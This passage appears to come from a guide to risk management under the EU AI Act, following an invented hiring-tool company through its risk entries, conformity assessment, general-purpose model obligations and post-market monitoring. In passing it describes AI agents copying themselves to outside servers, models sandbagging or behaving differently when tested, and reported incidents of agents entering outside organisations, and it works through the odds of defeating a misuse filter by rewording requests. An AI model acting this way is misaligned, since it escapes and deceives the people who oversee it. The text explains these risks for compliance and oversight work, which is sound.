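If each risk, test and release has its own number, staff can check whether the version a complaint is about included the measure against the age gap. For example, the entry for the age gap, D-4, might refer to test report T-31, which lists version 3.2 of the tool and the version of the supplier's model.

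Parts of the file also belong in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. It also requires the tool's accuracy for specific groups, the foreseeable sources of discrimination, and an explanation of why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate. The company should write these parts once and refer to them, because two copies will eventually differ.

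### Three model entries

These entries for the list of risks have one example from each origin. The first uses the earlier calculation of the age gap.

| | D-4: Age gap (design) | O-2: Untested change (operational) | U-3: Redundancies (use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model treats an old graduation date as a sign of outdated skills | An engineer changes the instructions to the model and releases them without repeating the tests | An employer ranks its own staff and dismisses those at the bottom, although the instructions exclude this |
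| Harm | Qualified applicants over 50 lose interviews because of their age. Level 3 | Qualified applicants lose interviews. Level 2, or level 3 if the change affects a protected group | Employees, mostly older and long-serving, lose jobs they already have. Level 4 |
| Estimate before measures | 400 extra wrongful rejections a year | Two faulty releases a year, each unnoticed for a week: about 150 extra wrongful rejections | One case last year, with 60 dismissals. The true rate could be about five cases a year, or 300 dismissals |
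| Measures | 1. Remove graduation dates and check each job requirement separately. 2. Leave borderline applications unlabelled for recruiters to read | 1. The release software blocks any version without a passed test report. 2. Each new version goes to two employers first | 1. Accept only applications for an open vacancy. 2. Block large uploads in which most email addresses belong to the employer. 3. Explain in the instructions why the tool is unsuitable |
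| Owner | Head of product | Lead engineer | Head of product |
| Who else can act | Model supplier, recruiters | Risk lead | Employers |
| Evidence | T-31: rates of 11% and 10%, with an interval for the gap of −0.7 to 2.7 points. T-32: no detectable effect of age details in 2,350 pairs of CVs. T-33: measure 2 halved wrongful rejections in a trial | T-35: the software blocked all five attempts to release an untested version | T-40: nine of ten attempts to rank staff CVs failed |
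| Residual risk | About 50 extra rejections a year. The employment lawyer traced them to jobs that need a recent safety certificate. Accepted | The tests could miss a fault. One such release a year, noticed within a week, would cause about four extra wrongful rejections. Accepted | An employer could open a sham vacancy and enter private email addresses. How often is unknown. Accepted until the next review |

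The estimate for O-2 assumes that a faulty version raises the wrongful rejection rate by ten percentage points. The tool handles applications from about 770 qualified people a week, so each faulty release adds about 77 wrongful rejections. Two average employers receive applications from about 38 qualified people a week, which gives the residual figure of about four. If the ten-point assumption is wrong, the company can correct both figures at once.

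The estimate for U-3 is much weaker because it rests on a single case among 40 employers. The upper figure of five cases allows for chance at 95% confidence, but not for cases the company never noticed.

A reviewer is also more likely to dispute U-3 than any other entry. The company accepted the remaining risk because exploiting the gap requires deliberate deception, and a stricter block would shut out employees who are genuinely applying for internal vacancies. A reviewer could answer that the harm is severe enough to justify phoning every employer that uploads 200 applications in a day. The reviewer can make that argument because the entry describes the one attempt that succeeded. If it had recorded only "upload controls tested", nobody outside the team would know that a gap remained.

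### How a reviewer finds common defects

By comparing documents and asking for evidence, a reviewer can find many defects without knowing machine learning. The standard for the review is Article 9, which the European Commission reproduces in its current form.

Some companies copy a list of AI risks from a template and change only the product name. A copied list often includes hazards that cannot occur, such as "the system learns harmful behaviour from users" for a tool that does not learn after release. It also omits hazards specific to the product, such as scanned CVs that the software cannot read. A reviewer can check the list against ten complaints from the past year. If eight have no matching entry, the company has probably not analysed its own product.

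To check whether a threshold was set after the test, the reviewer compares its date with the date of the first test run. The date on the plan is weak evidence because anyone can type it. An automatic version history is better, and so is a copy that the company emailed to an outsider before the test. A limit of 3.8 points beside a result of 3.7 should also raise suspicion, especially if an earlier version of the plan had a limit of three. The reviewer should ask for the logs of every run, including those that were never reported.

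If 40 of 60 entries have "see instructions for use" as their only measure, the company has probably skipped the first stage of Article 9(5). The reviewer can pick five of these entries and ask which design changes the engineers considered. The engineers should be able to name a change and explain why it was technically infeasible or created a worse risk, and not just answer that customers are responsible.

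A risk in the plan may have no real owner. Its entry may name a department, or somebody who left the company last year. Even a current employee named as the owner may not be managing the risk, and may first learn of the entry when the reviewer interviews them. The reviewer should ask the owner what result would make them stop a release, and whether they have ever stopped one.

To find missing links between the plan and its tests, a reviewer can look for the test that supports each entry's residual risk, and for the entry that records each failed test. The second check is more revealing, because companies are more likely to leave out bad results than good ones. A test report for version 3.0 is also weak evidence about version 3.2, unless the company can show that the changes in between could not affect the result.

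A reviewer with only one day can check a random sample of entries instead of all of them. If 12 of the 60 entries have no valid test behind them, a random sample of ten has a 91% chance of including at least one of those 12. The reviewer should draw the sample, because the company would offer its best entries.

### Who checks the file

For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Other cases call for a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Article 43 divides the cases like this:

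| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems under point 1, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems under point 1 | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | A notified body, under the rules for that product |

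The example company therefore assesses its own tool. Under Annex VI, it must verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17, use the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and check that its development process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

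Recital 125 explains the preference for self-assessment. Professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety, and other AI systems pose different risks, so the legislators wanted to limit the certifiers' role at first. Outside review also costs money and can delay improvements. The drawback of self-assessment is that the company with the most to gain from releasing a hiring tool decides whether the evidence is good enough. A few days of outside review would reduce that problem, but the Act does not require it.

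National authorities can examine the documentation later, and bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it when their work requires it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will take responsibility for conformity assessments of systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model, with some exceptions.

### Simplified documentation for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, these companies are larger than medium-sized enterprises but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet total of at most €129 million.

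With the simpler form, the example company can summarise its method in two pages instead of ten, but the work stays the same, and an authority can still ask why the company accepted the risk in U-3. Keeping a less detailed file would save the company little, because its own staff need the details when they change the tool.

### Retention

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the records of the quality management system and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The company should keep the whole risk management file as well. Article 18 does not name that file, but the technical documentation includes the signed test reports, and the quality management system includes the Article 9 process. If the company releases a version in January 2028, it has to keep the file for that version until January 2038,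 even if it has since replaced the version.

By then, the supplier will probably have withdrawn the model, and nobody will be able to repeat the tests. The company should therefore store the tool's outputs as well as the summary of the results. However, EU data protection law does not allow organisations to keep applicants' personal data for longer than they need it. Using fictitious test CVs avoids most of this problem. If the company tests with real CVs, it can keep the scores and group totals and delete the CVs once it no longer needs them.

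A small company may not survive for ten years. Article 18(2) leaves each member state to decide how the documents remain available to authorities if a provider goes bankrupt or closes.

### Penalties

Under Article 99, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 9, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and, under the amendment, small mid-caps, the maximum is the lower of the two.

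| Provider | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The example company, with a turnover of €8 million | €240,000 | €240,000 |
| A small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million | €3.6 million | €3.6 million |
| A large company with a turnover of €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

Before the amendment, the maximum fine for the small mid-cap would have been €15 million. When setting the actual fine, authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, whether it was intentional, and whether the company cooperated.

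Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request from an authority or notified body is a separate breach, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For the example company, the maximum is €80,000. A manager who backdates a threshold to hide a breach of Article 9(8) and then sends the plan to an authority could therefore expose the company to a second fine.

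An authority can also order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The example company has only one product, so a six-month withdrawal could cost it about €4 million in sales, far more than the largest possible fine.

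## Assessing and documenting the systemic risks of a general-purpose model

Article 55 of the AI Act bases risk assessment on what a model can do, because the firm that supplies the ranking tool's language model cannot base it on an intended purpose, as the tool's developer does. Other customers build tutoring programs and coding assistants on the same model, and some people will try to use it for crime.

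### Which models carry systemic risk

Article 3(65), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page quotes, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
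3. It can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

The condition about capabilities excludes many familiar harms. Small, old models can write spam, so spam is not specific to the most advanced ones. A model breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help is more likely to meet the condition.

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of business users in the EU.

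The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. If the supplier's model has 100 billion parameters and trained on 50 trillion tokens, the estimate is 3 × 10^25, three times the threshold. The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

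A provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk because of the amount of computation used to train it. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the provider has to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk.

A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original, which here is 10^25 calculations. If the example company trained the supplier's model further on 200,000 CVs of 2,000 tokens each, it would use about 2.4 × 10^20 calculations, or about 1/40,000 of that. Article 55 would still not apply to the company, but it would have to test the changed tool under Article 9.

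The threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement at the top of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 within a few years. They urge the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure, which it can do under Article 51(3) without a new law.

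### The duties in Article 55

On top of the duties for all general-purpose models, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. The assessment must cover risks from the model's development, release and use, so Article 55 applies more clearly to the developer's own operations than Article 9 does.

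Until a harmonised standard exists, providers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

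### Identifying the risks

The Code's safety chapter requires a full assessment at least before release. The provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training computation.

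Every signatory has to assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

| Risk | What the provider assesses | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes attacks much worse | Someone without training gets expert help with a weapon |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | A coding agent copies itself to servers outside the company |
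| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Criminals with few skills attack dozens of hospitals at once |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers | A campaign runs private conversations with a million voters and adapts its arguments to each |

The provider also has to look for other systemic risks, starting from the five types of harm in the Act's definition and considering where each could come from. The Code lists three kinds of source: capabilities (what the model can do), propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its surroundings allow, such as access to tools or the internet). A model that can break into networks is more dangerous if it also tends to ignore restrictions, and even more dangerous if it has internet access.

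Discriminatory bias is on the Code's list of propensities, so the supplier should at least consider it. But the supplier could argue that hiring bias is not specific to advanced models, because the oldest model in the audit by Gao and colleagues also favoured White names. The example company therefore should not expect its supplier's assessment to cover the faults that matter most to job applicants.

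### Cyber offence: from scenario to estimate

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios that show how the harm could happen. In one scenario, a criminal with basic programming skills might ask the model to find a way into a hospital's network, gain administrator rights, and encrypt the patient records for ransom. The criminal then repeats the attack elsewhere.

The supplier begins the analysis with information that does not depend on its model, such as past attacks, interviews with security experts and the abilities of rival models. It uses this information to identify which step of an attack currently stops unskilled criminals. If they can already buy stolen passwords but cannot move through a network, the tests should concentrate on that step.

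Suppose the supplier then builds 40 simulated networks, like those of ordinary hospitals, to evaluate the model. Its own team tests a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and it breaks into 10 of the networks. Outside evaluators then give the same version better software tools and more attempts, and it breaks into 18.

The gap between 25% and 45% comes from elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full abilities. The Code requires testers to be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers in the scenario, and to minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The evaluation team also needs adequate time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most methods.

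Signatories also have to bring in qualified outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call, finds nobody suitable. In the example, the supplier would have relied on the lower figure if it had tested alone.

The supplier can now estimate the risk. Suppose experts think that 100 unskilled criminals a year would attempt such an attack, that 2% would succeed without the model, and that each success costs €5 million. With the unrestricted model, 45% would succeed. That means 43 more successful attacks and €215 million in additional damage a year.

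Only the 45% figure comes from testing the model. If the true number of attempts is 1,000, the damage is ten times higher. The simulated networks also have no staff who might notice an intruder, whereas a real criminal can try many hospitals until one attack works. The Code accepts estimates in words as well as numbers, but a reviewer can at least see from the calculation which assumption to challenge.

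### Tiers and the safety margin

For each of the four specified risks, the provider has to define "systemic risk tiers", levels of risk based on what a model can do. They must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The supplier's tiers for cyber offence might be:

| Tier | Capability | Test result | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speeds up the work of skilled attackers | Below Tier 2 | Monitoring for misuse |
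| 2 | Lets people with basic skills attack ordinary networks | Breaks into 50% of the ordinary networks | Filters, identity checks, protected parameters |
| 3 | Attacks well-defended infrastructure without human help | Breaks into 20% of 30 hardened networks | No general release |

The Code requires a safety margin, so a provider can't conclude that its model is still in Tier 1 just because the evaluators' 45% is below the 50% threshold. The margin has to allow for errors in the assessment, improvements in the model's abilities after the tests, and safeguards that fail.

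Suppose the supplier treats a tier as reached when the upper end of the test's 95% confidence interval comes within five points of the threshold. The interval allows for chance, and the five points allow for better tools after release. The supplier's own result has an interval of 14% to 40%, so the model would stay in Tier 1. The outside evaluators' result has an interval of 31% to 60%, which would put the model in Tier 2.

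On the hardened networks, the model fails all 30 attempts, but its true success rate could be as high as about 11%. Adding the extra five points brings this to about 16%, which is below the 20% threshold, so the model has not reached Tier 3.

The five-point margin is a judgement. The Code sets no minimum, so a provider eager to release its model could choose a margin of one point. Under the Code, though, the provider should justify how its criteria make the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can question that justification.

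### Safety and security measures

The model needs the Tier 2 safeguards before release. The Code's examples of safety measures include removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and giving vetted users access first. The measures the provider chooses must withstand attempts to get around them.

Misuse is harder to prevent when a criminal can make many attempts. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with an attack. A criminal who rewords the request 200 times has an 87% chance of getting through at least once. If the supplier closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5% per account. A criminal with 20 accounts would have about a 63% chance, so identity checks matter as much as the filter.

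Security measures protect the model's parameters from theft, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's filters. The provider must name the attackers it defends against. These must include insiders as well as outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, and its measures against insiders include isolating models from other systems, the precaution that failed in the Hugging Face break-in.

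A provider can skip the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable model. It can also stop protecting a model's parameters once it has published them. Publishing the parameters of a Tier 2 model would make its filters and identity checks useless, because users could remove them.

### The decision to release

With the safeguards on, the outside evaluators try again and break into two of the 40 networks, or 5%. At that rate, the model would cause three extra attacks a year instead of 43. The upper end of the interval is about 17%, which would mean 15 extra attacks a year.

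Under the Code, the supplier may proceed only if it judges each systemic risk, and all of them combined, to be acceptable. Suppose its criterion for Tier 2 is that the upper end of the range stays below 20%. The model would meet that criterion, so the supplier could offer it through its own servers with the safeguards on, and keep the unrestricted version for vetted security firms that look for flaws in their clients' networks. If the model had failed, the supplier would have had to add safeguards, narrow access or not release it.

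The supplier also has to record what would overturn its decision, such as the publication of a reliable way around the filters or a new software tool that lets the model break into hardened networks.

### The Framework and the Model Report

A signatory records this work in two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes the company's process for managing systemic risk. The Safety and Security Model Report gives the results of that process for one model.

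| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | All the company's models with systemic risk | One model, or several that make sense only together |
| Main contents | Trigger points, tiers, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, responsibilities, procedure for updates | Description of the model, reasons for release, test results, safeguards, outside reports |
| Due | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | By release |
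| What the AI Office sees | The full text, within five business days of the company's approval | The full text, apart from anything national security law requires the company to remove |
| What the public sees | A summary, if assessing or reducing systemic risks requires one | The same |

Both deadlines for the Framework apply. If the supplier notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 and plans to release the model on 22 March, it has to approve the Framework by 8 March.

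Unlike the plan for the ranking tool, the Framework includes forecasts. For each risk with tiers, the provider estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If the provider expects a Tier 3 model within nine months but needs a year to build adequate security, it can see the problem from the forecast while there is still time to slow down. Responsibilities in the Framework follow Measure 8.1, the scheme the example company borrowed.

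The Model Report has to contain enough evidence for an outsider to challenge its conclusions. The provider includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explains how it ran and scored the tests, and adds at least five samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are chosen at random so that the provider can't pick only reassuring ones. The provider also compares the risk with the safeguards on (three attacks in the example) to the risk with the model's full abilities (43 attacks).

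The provider has to state how it intends the model to behave and include the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). The provider also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

A provider may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith. In that case, the provider must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the wider risks. Smaller companies may give less detail.

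Causes in design, operations and customer use appear in both documents, although the Code does not sort risks this way:

| Where the cause lies | In the Framework | In the Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Tiers based on the model's capabilities | Training method and data; tests of what the model can and tends to do |
| Operations | Tests during development; who is responsible; security planned for each tier | How the company uses the model in its own research; who tested it and with what resources |
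| Customer use | Access rules planned for each tier | Expected uses; assumptions about the products others will build |

The operations row needs close attention from reviewers, because a company can analyse criminal customers at length and say little about its own agents. The Model Report has to cover the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. If that entry reads "internal use only", the AI Office would not learn what the agents can access.

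The example company has no right to see either document in full. It can read any published summary and ask in its contract for the results relevant to hiring.

### A similar document in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required a comparable framework since 1 January 2026. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. They must explain how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased parameters, and how they manage risks from using their models internally.

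California also requires these developers to publish their framework, follow it and review it every year. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. With each new model, they publish a shorter transparency report. California relies mainly on publication as a check, whereas in Europe the AI Office gets the full documents and the public may get a summary. Violating the California rules can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

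The California law covers fewer harms than the EU's Code. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law's clause on cyberattacks applies to models that act without meaningful human oversight, so it would probably not cover a criminal who directs a model step by step in an attack on one hospital. The EU's Code covers such help if it contributes to large-scale attacks. A company subject to both laws could use one framework, but its analysis would have to cover the wider European list.

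### How well such documents have held up

Several companies published safety frameworks before either law required them, so there is some evidence on their quality. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. They grouped the criteria under identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance.

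The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, or described a systematic search for unknown risks.

The study scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Different criteria would also have produced different percentages. The 52% figure is harder to dismiss, because it shows that most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The scores predate the Commission's enforcement powers, and companies often revise these documents.

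METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) tested a company's reasoning instead of its procedures. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

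It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

If a report accepts a model's systemic risk because the model has limited capability, its conclusion would look sound by itself, but the reason stops holding as soon as a more capable model arrives. A supplier that relies on this reason should list the next jump in capability among the events that would overturn its decision.

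### Objections and replies

The Code is voluntary, so a company with poor safeguards can decline to sign it, but Article 55 still binds that company. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines, companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. By staying out, a company gains the freedom to argue about what "assess and mitigate" requires, since the Act mentions neither tiers nor safety margins.

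A more serious problem is that providers set their own tiers. A rival of the supplier could test its model on harder networks, score 20%, and call the same abilities Tier 1. Both sets of tiers would be measurable. The argument for letting providers do this is that nobody yet knows the right thresholds, and a fixed one could be obsolete within a year. The AI Office also receives every signatory's Framework and can compare them, but that helps only if it has the staff to notice when two companies use the same label for different dangers. Comparison would be easier if providers had to run at least one common test.

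Risk measurements are unreliable even when providers act in good faith. The supplier's result rose from 25% to 45% with better tools, and nobody knows what it would be with still better ones. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Safety margins and outside evaluators reduce the problem, but a provider has to set the margin without knowing the size of the error. For the worst harms, it makes sense to choose safeguards that would still be adequate if the model turned out to belong one tier higher.

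Assessing each of the four risks takes specialists, outside evaluators and several weeks of work, and may delay the release. For a company that can afford to train one of the most advanced models, the expense is a small part of the budget. Cost will be a stronger objection if the threshold of 10^25 stays in place and hundreds of ordinary models exceed it. The Code already lets a provider skip several steps, including outside evaluation, if its model scores no higher than an assessed one on tests of general and dangerous abilities and nothing else suggests more risk.

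### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

Christoph describes the AI Office's enforcement powers as a sequence. The Office can first demand documents under Article 91. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, with independent experts and access to the source code. It can then require safeguards or, in the extreme case, a recall under Article 93. If a provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

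WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, and losing access to the EU market could cost more.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. All the recipients were providers of general-purpose models, and those whose models have systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose model providers, infers that the Office expects them to have their documents ready. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's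 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The Commission's tone hardened in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, when a spokesperson said that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered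 were insufficient.

The Office is doing this with few people. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that 38 more people were about to start, but according to Soares, these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

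The safety team would have about two and a half people per provider if it supervised 15 providers, but one person for every five providers if it supervised 200. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and these staffing levels leave it little choice.

The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. If the supplier withheld information that the example company needs, the company could report it through the last of these.

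Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers this year's incidents. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google also disclosed an incident, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release, so an unreleased model that breaks out of a test would fall outside Article 55. But Article 55 expressly covers risks from development, which would mean little if the duty began only at release.

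The answer may depend on whether the agents ran on a version of a model already on the EU market. For risk assessment, the Code treats the most advanced versions, with or without safeguards, as parts of one model. Its signatories also accept that they should manage systemic risks during development. Until a court decides, a provider would be unwise to leave its own tests out of the Framework, because an agent that escapes can harm outsiders whether or not the model is on sale.

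## Updating the plan after release

The estimates in a risk management plan are based on tests, trials and assumptions about how people will behave. Once employers use the tool for real vacancies, the company can check those estimates against actual results. Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and Article 9(2)(c) requires it to evaluate any further risks that the data reveal.

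### What the 2026 amendment changed

The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan. The European Union removed the Commission's power to do so in the 2026 amendment, so that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers must still write a plan and include it in the technical documentation. Since the template may arrive only three months before the duties for hiring tools begin, the example company should write its own version before the template arrives.

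The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. White & Case point out that the amendment postponed only duties in Chapter III, while the monitoring duty (Article 72) and the incident reporting duty (Article 73) are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* therefore lists both as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. But Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in the postponed part, so it is hard to see which systems the two duties could cover yet. The example company still has a practical reason to start early, because without a year of earlier data it will not know what a normal rejection rate is.

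### What to collect and how often to review it

| Source | What the company collects | Review | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Invitations and rejections for each vacancy, by age band | Monthly | Decisions that recruiters do not record |
| Logs | Version, criteria, score, label and warnings for each application | Weekly | Anything that happens outside the tool |
| Complaints | Every complaint about a ranking, from applicants or employers | Within two working days, plus a monthly count | People who never complain |
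| Tests | Results for the reference CVs, and a full discrimination test | Daily for the reference CVs, yearly for the full test | Faults that the test CVs do not trigger |

The company has to get the employers' data through the contract, because the Act does not give it a general right to their hiring records. It also has to store each applicant's age band where the model cannot read it. If the company deleted every sign of age to protect older applicants, it could no longer check whether the protection worked.

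If reviews are too frequent, each one may have too little data to detect a problem. If people over 50 send a quarter of all applications, an average employer receives about 24 from them in a week, too few to tell a real rise in rejections from chance. A quarterly review would have enough data, but a fault could continue for three months before the review found it.

After each review, the risk lead should record whether each finding changed an existing entry in the list of risks, led to a new one, or needed no action. If a finding needed no action, the risk lead should also record why.

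### Tracing a rise in rejections at six employers

Suppose employers normally reject 80% of applicants over 50. An average employer receives 104 applications a month from this group and rejects about 83. The plan sets an alarm at 92 rejections, which an average employer would reach by chance in about one month in 60. With 40 employers, the company should expect a false alarm roughly every six weeks.

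In March 2028, six employers exceed the limit at once, which would almost never happen by chance. Together they have rejected 555 of 625 applicants over 50, instead of the usual 500. The rejection rate for younger applicants has hardly changed. Across all 40 employers, the rate for people over 50 has risen only from 80% to 81.3%, so a company watching only the overall average could easily have missed the problem.

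The risk lead first suspects the model, because the age gap in entry D-4 seems to have returned. But a fault in the model should affect most employers, not just six. The risk lead next suspects an unannounced update by the supplier. The reference CVs show no change, but they may not cover the kinds of job that these six employers advertise. An engineer therefore runs the 625 applications again on February's version of the tool and model, which the supplier still offers, and gets almost the same labels.

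The engineer then compares the employers' settings. In late February, all six added the same criterion: "no more than ten years' experience". A consultant who advises them had recommended it as a way to reduce salary costs. The engineer removes the criterion and runs the applications a third time:

| Run | Applicants over 50 with a negative label |
|---|---|
| March version, with the new criterion | 515 |
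| February version, with the new criterion | 513 |
| March version, without the new criterion | 461 |

The criterion accounts for 54 of the negative labels, which is almost the whole rise in rejections. As the evidence comes in, the entry, the measure and the owner change:

| | First suspicion | Second suspicion | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | D-4: Age gap | D-7: Change to the supplier's model | U-4: Limits on experience |
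| Origin | Design | Design | Use |
| Measure | Correct how the model scores long careers | Return to the February version | The tool rejects upper limits on experience unless the employer justifies them |
| Owner | Head of product | Lead engineer | Head of support, who deals with the employers |

If the company had acted on its first suspicion, it would have changed the rankings at 34 unaffected employers and left the criterion in place. The risk lead should keep the two rejected explanations in the file, with the test results, so nobody has to investigate them again.

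The origin recorded for U-4 could still change. If the consultant copied the criterion from the company's training slides, the entry would also need an operational cause. If the tool suggested the wording to recruiters, the company would have to file the entry under design.

If the measure works, rejections of people over 50 at the six employers should fall back to about 500 in April's figures. If they are still at 540, either the measure has failed or there is a second cause.

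### What triggers action

The plan should list the events that require a response before the next regular review, and say what happens first:

| Trigger | Example | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Breached threshold | Six employers pass the limit of 92 | The risk lead opens an investigation the same day |
| Serious incident | The tool excludes applicants from one ethnic group | The company saves the evidence and starts counting the days to the reporting deadline |
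| Substantial modification | The company wants to add scores for video interviews | It repeats the risk analysis and the conformity assessment before release |
| New use | Employers start ranking temporary workers for single shifts | The head of product decides whether to test this use or block it |
| Supplier's change | The supplier announces a new model version | An engineer runs the reference CVs on both versions |

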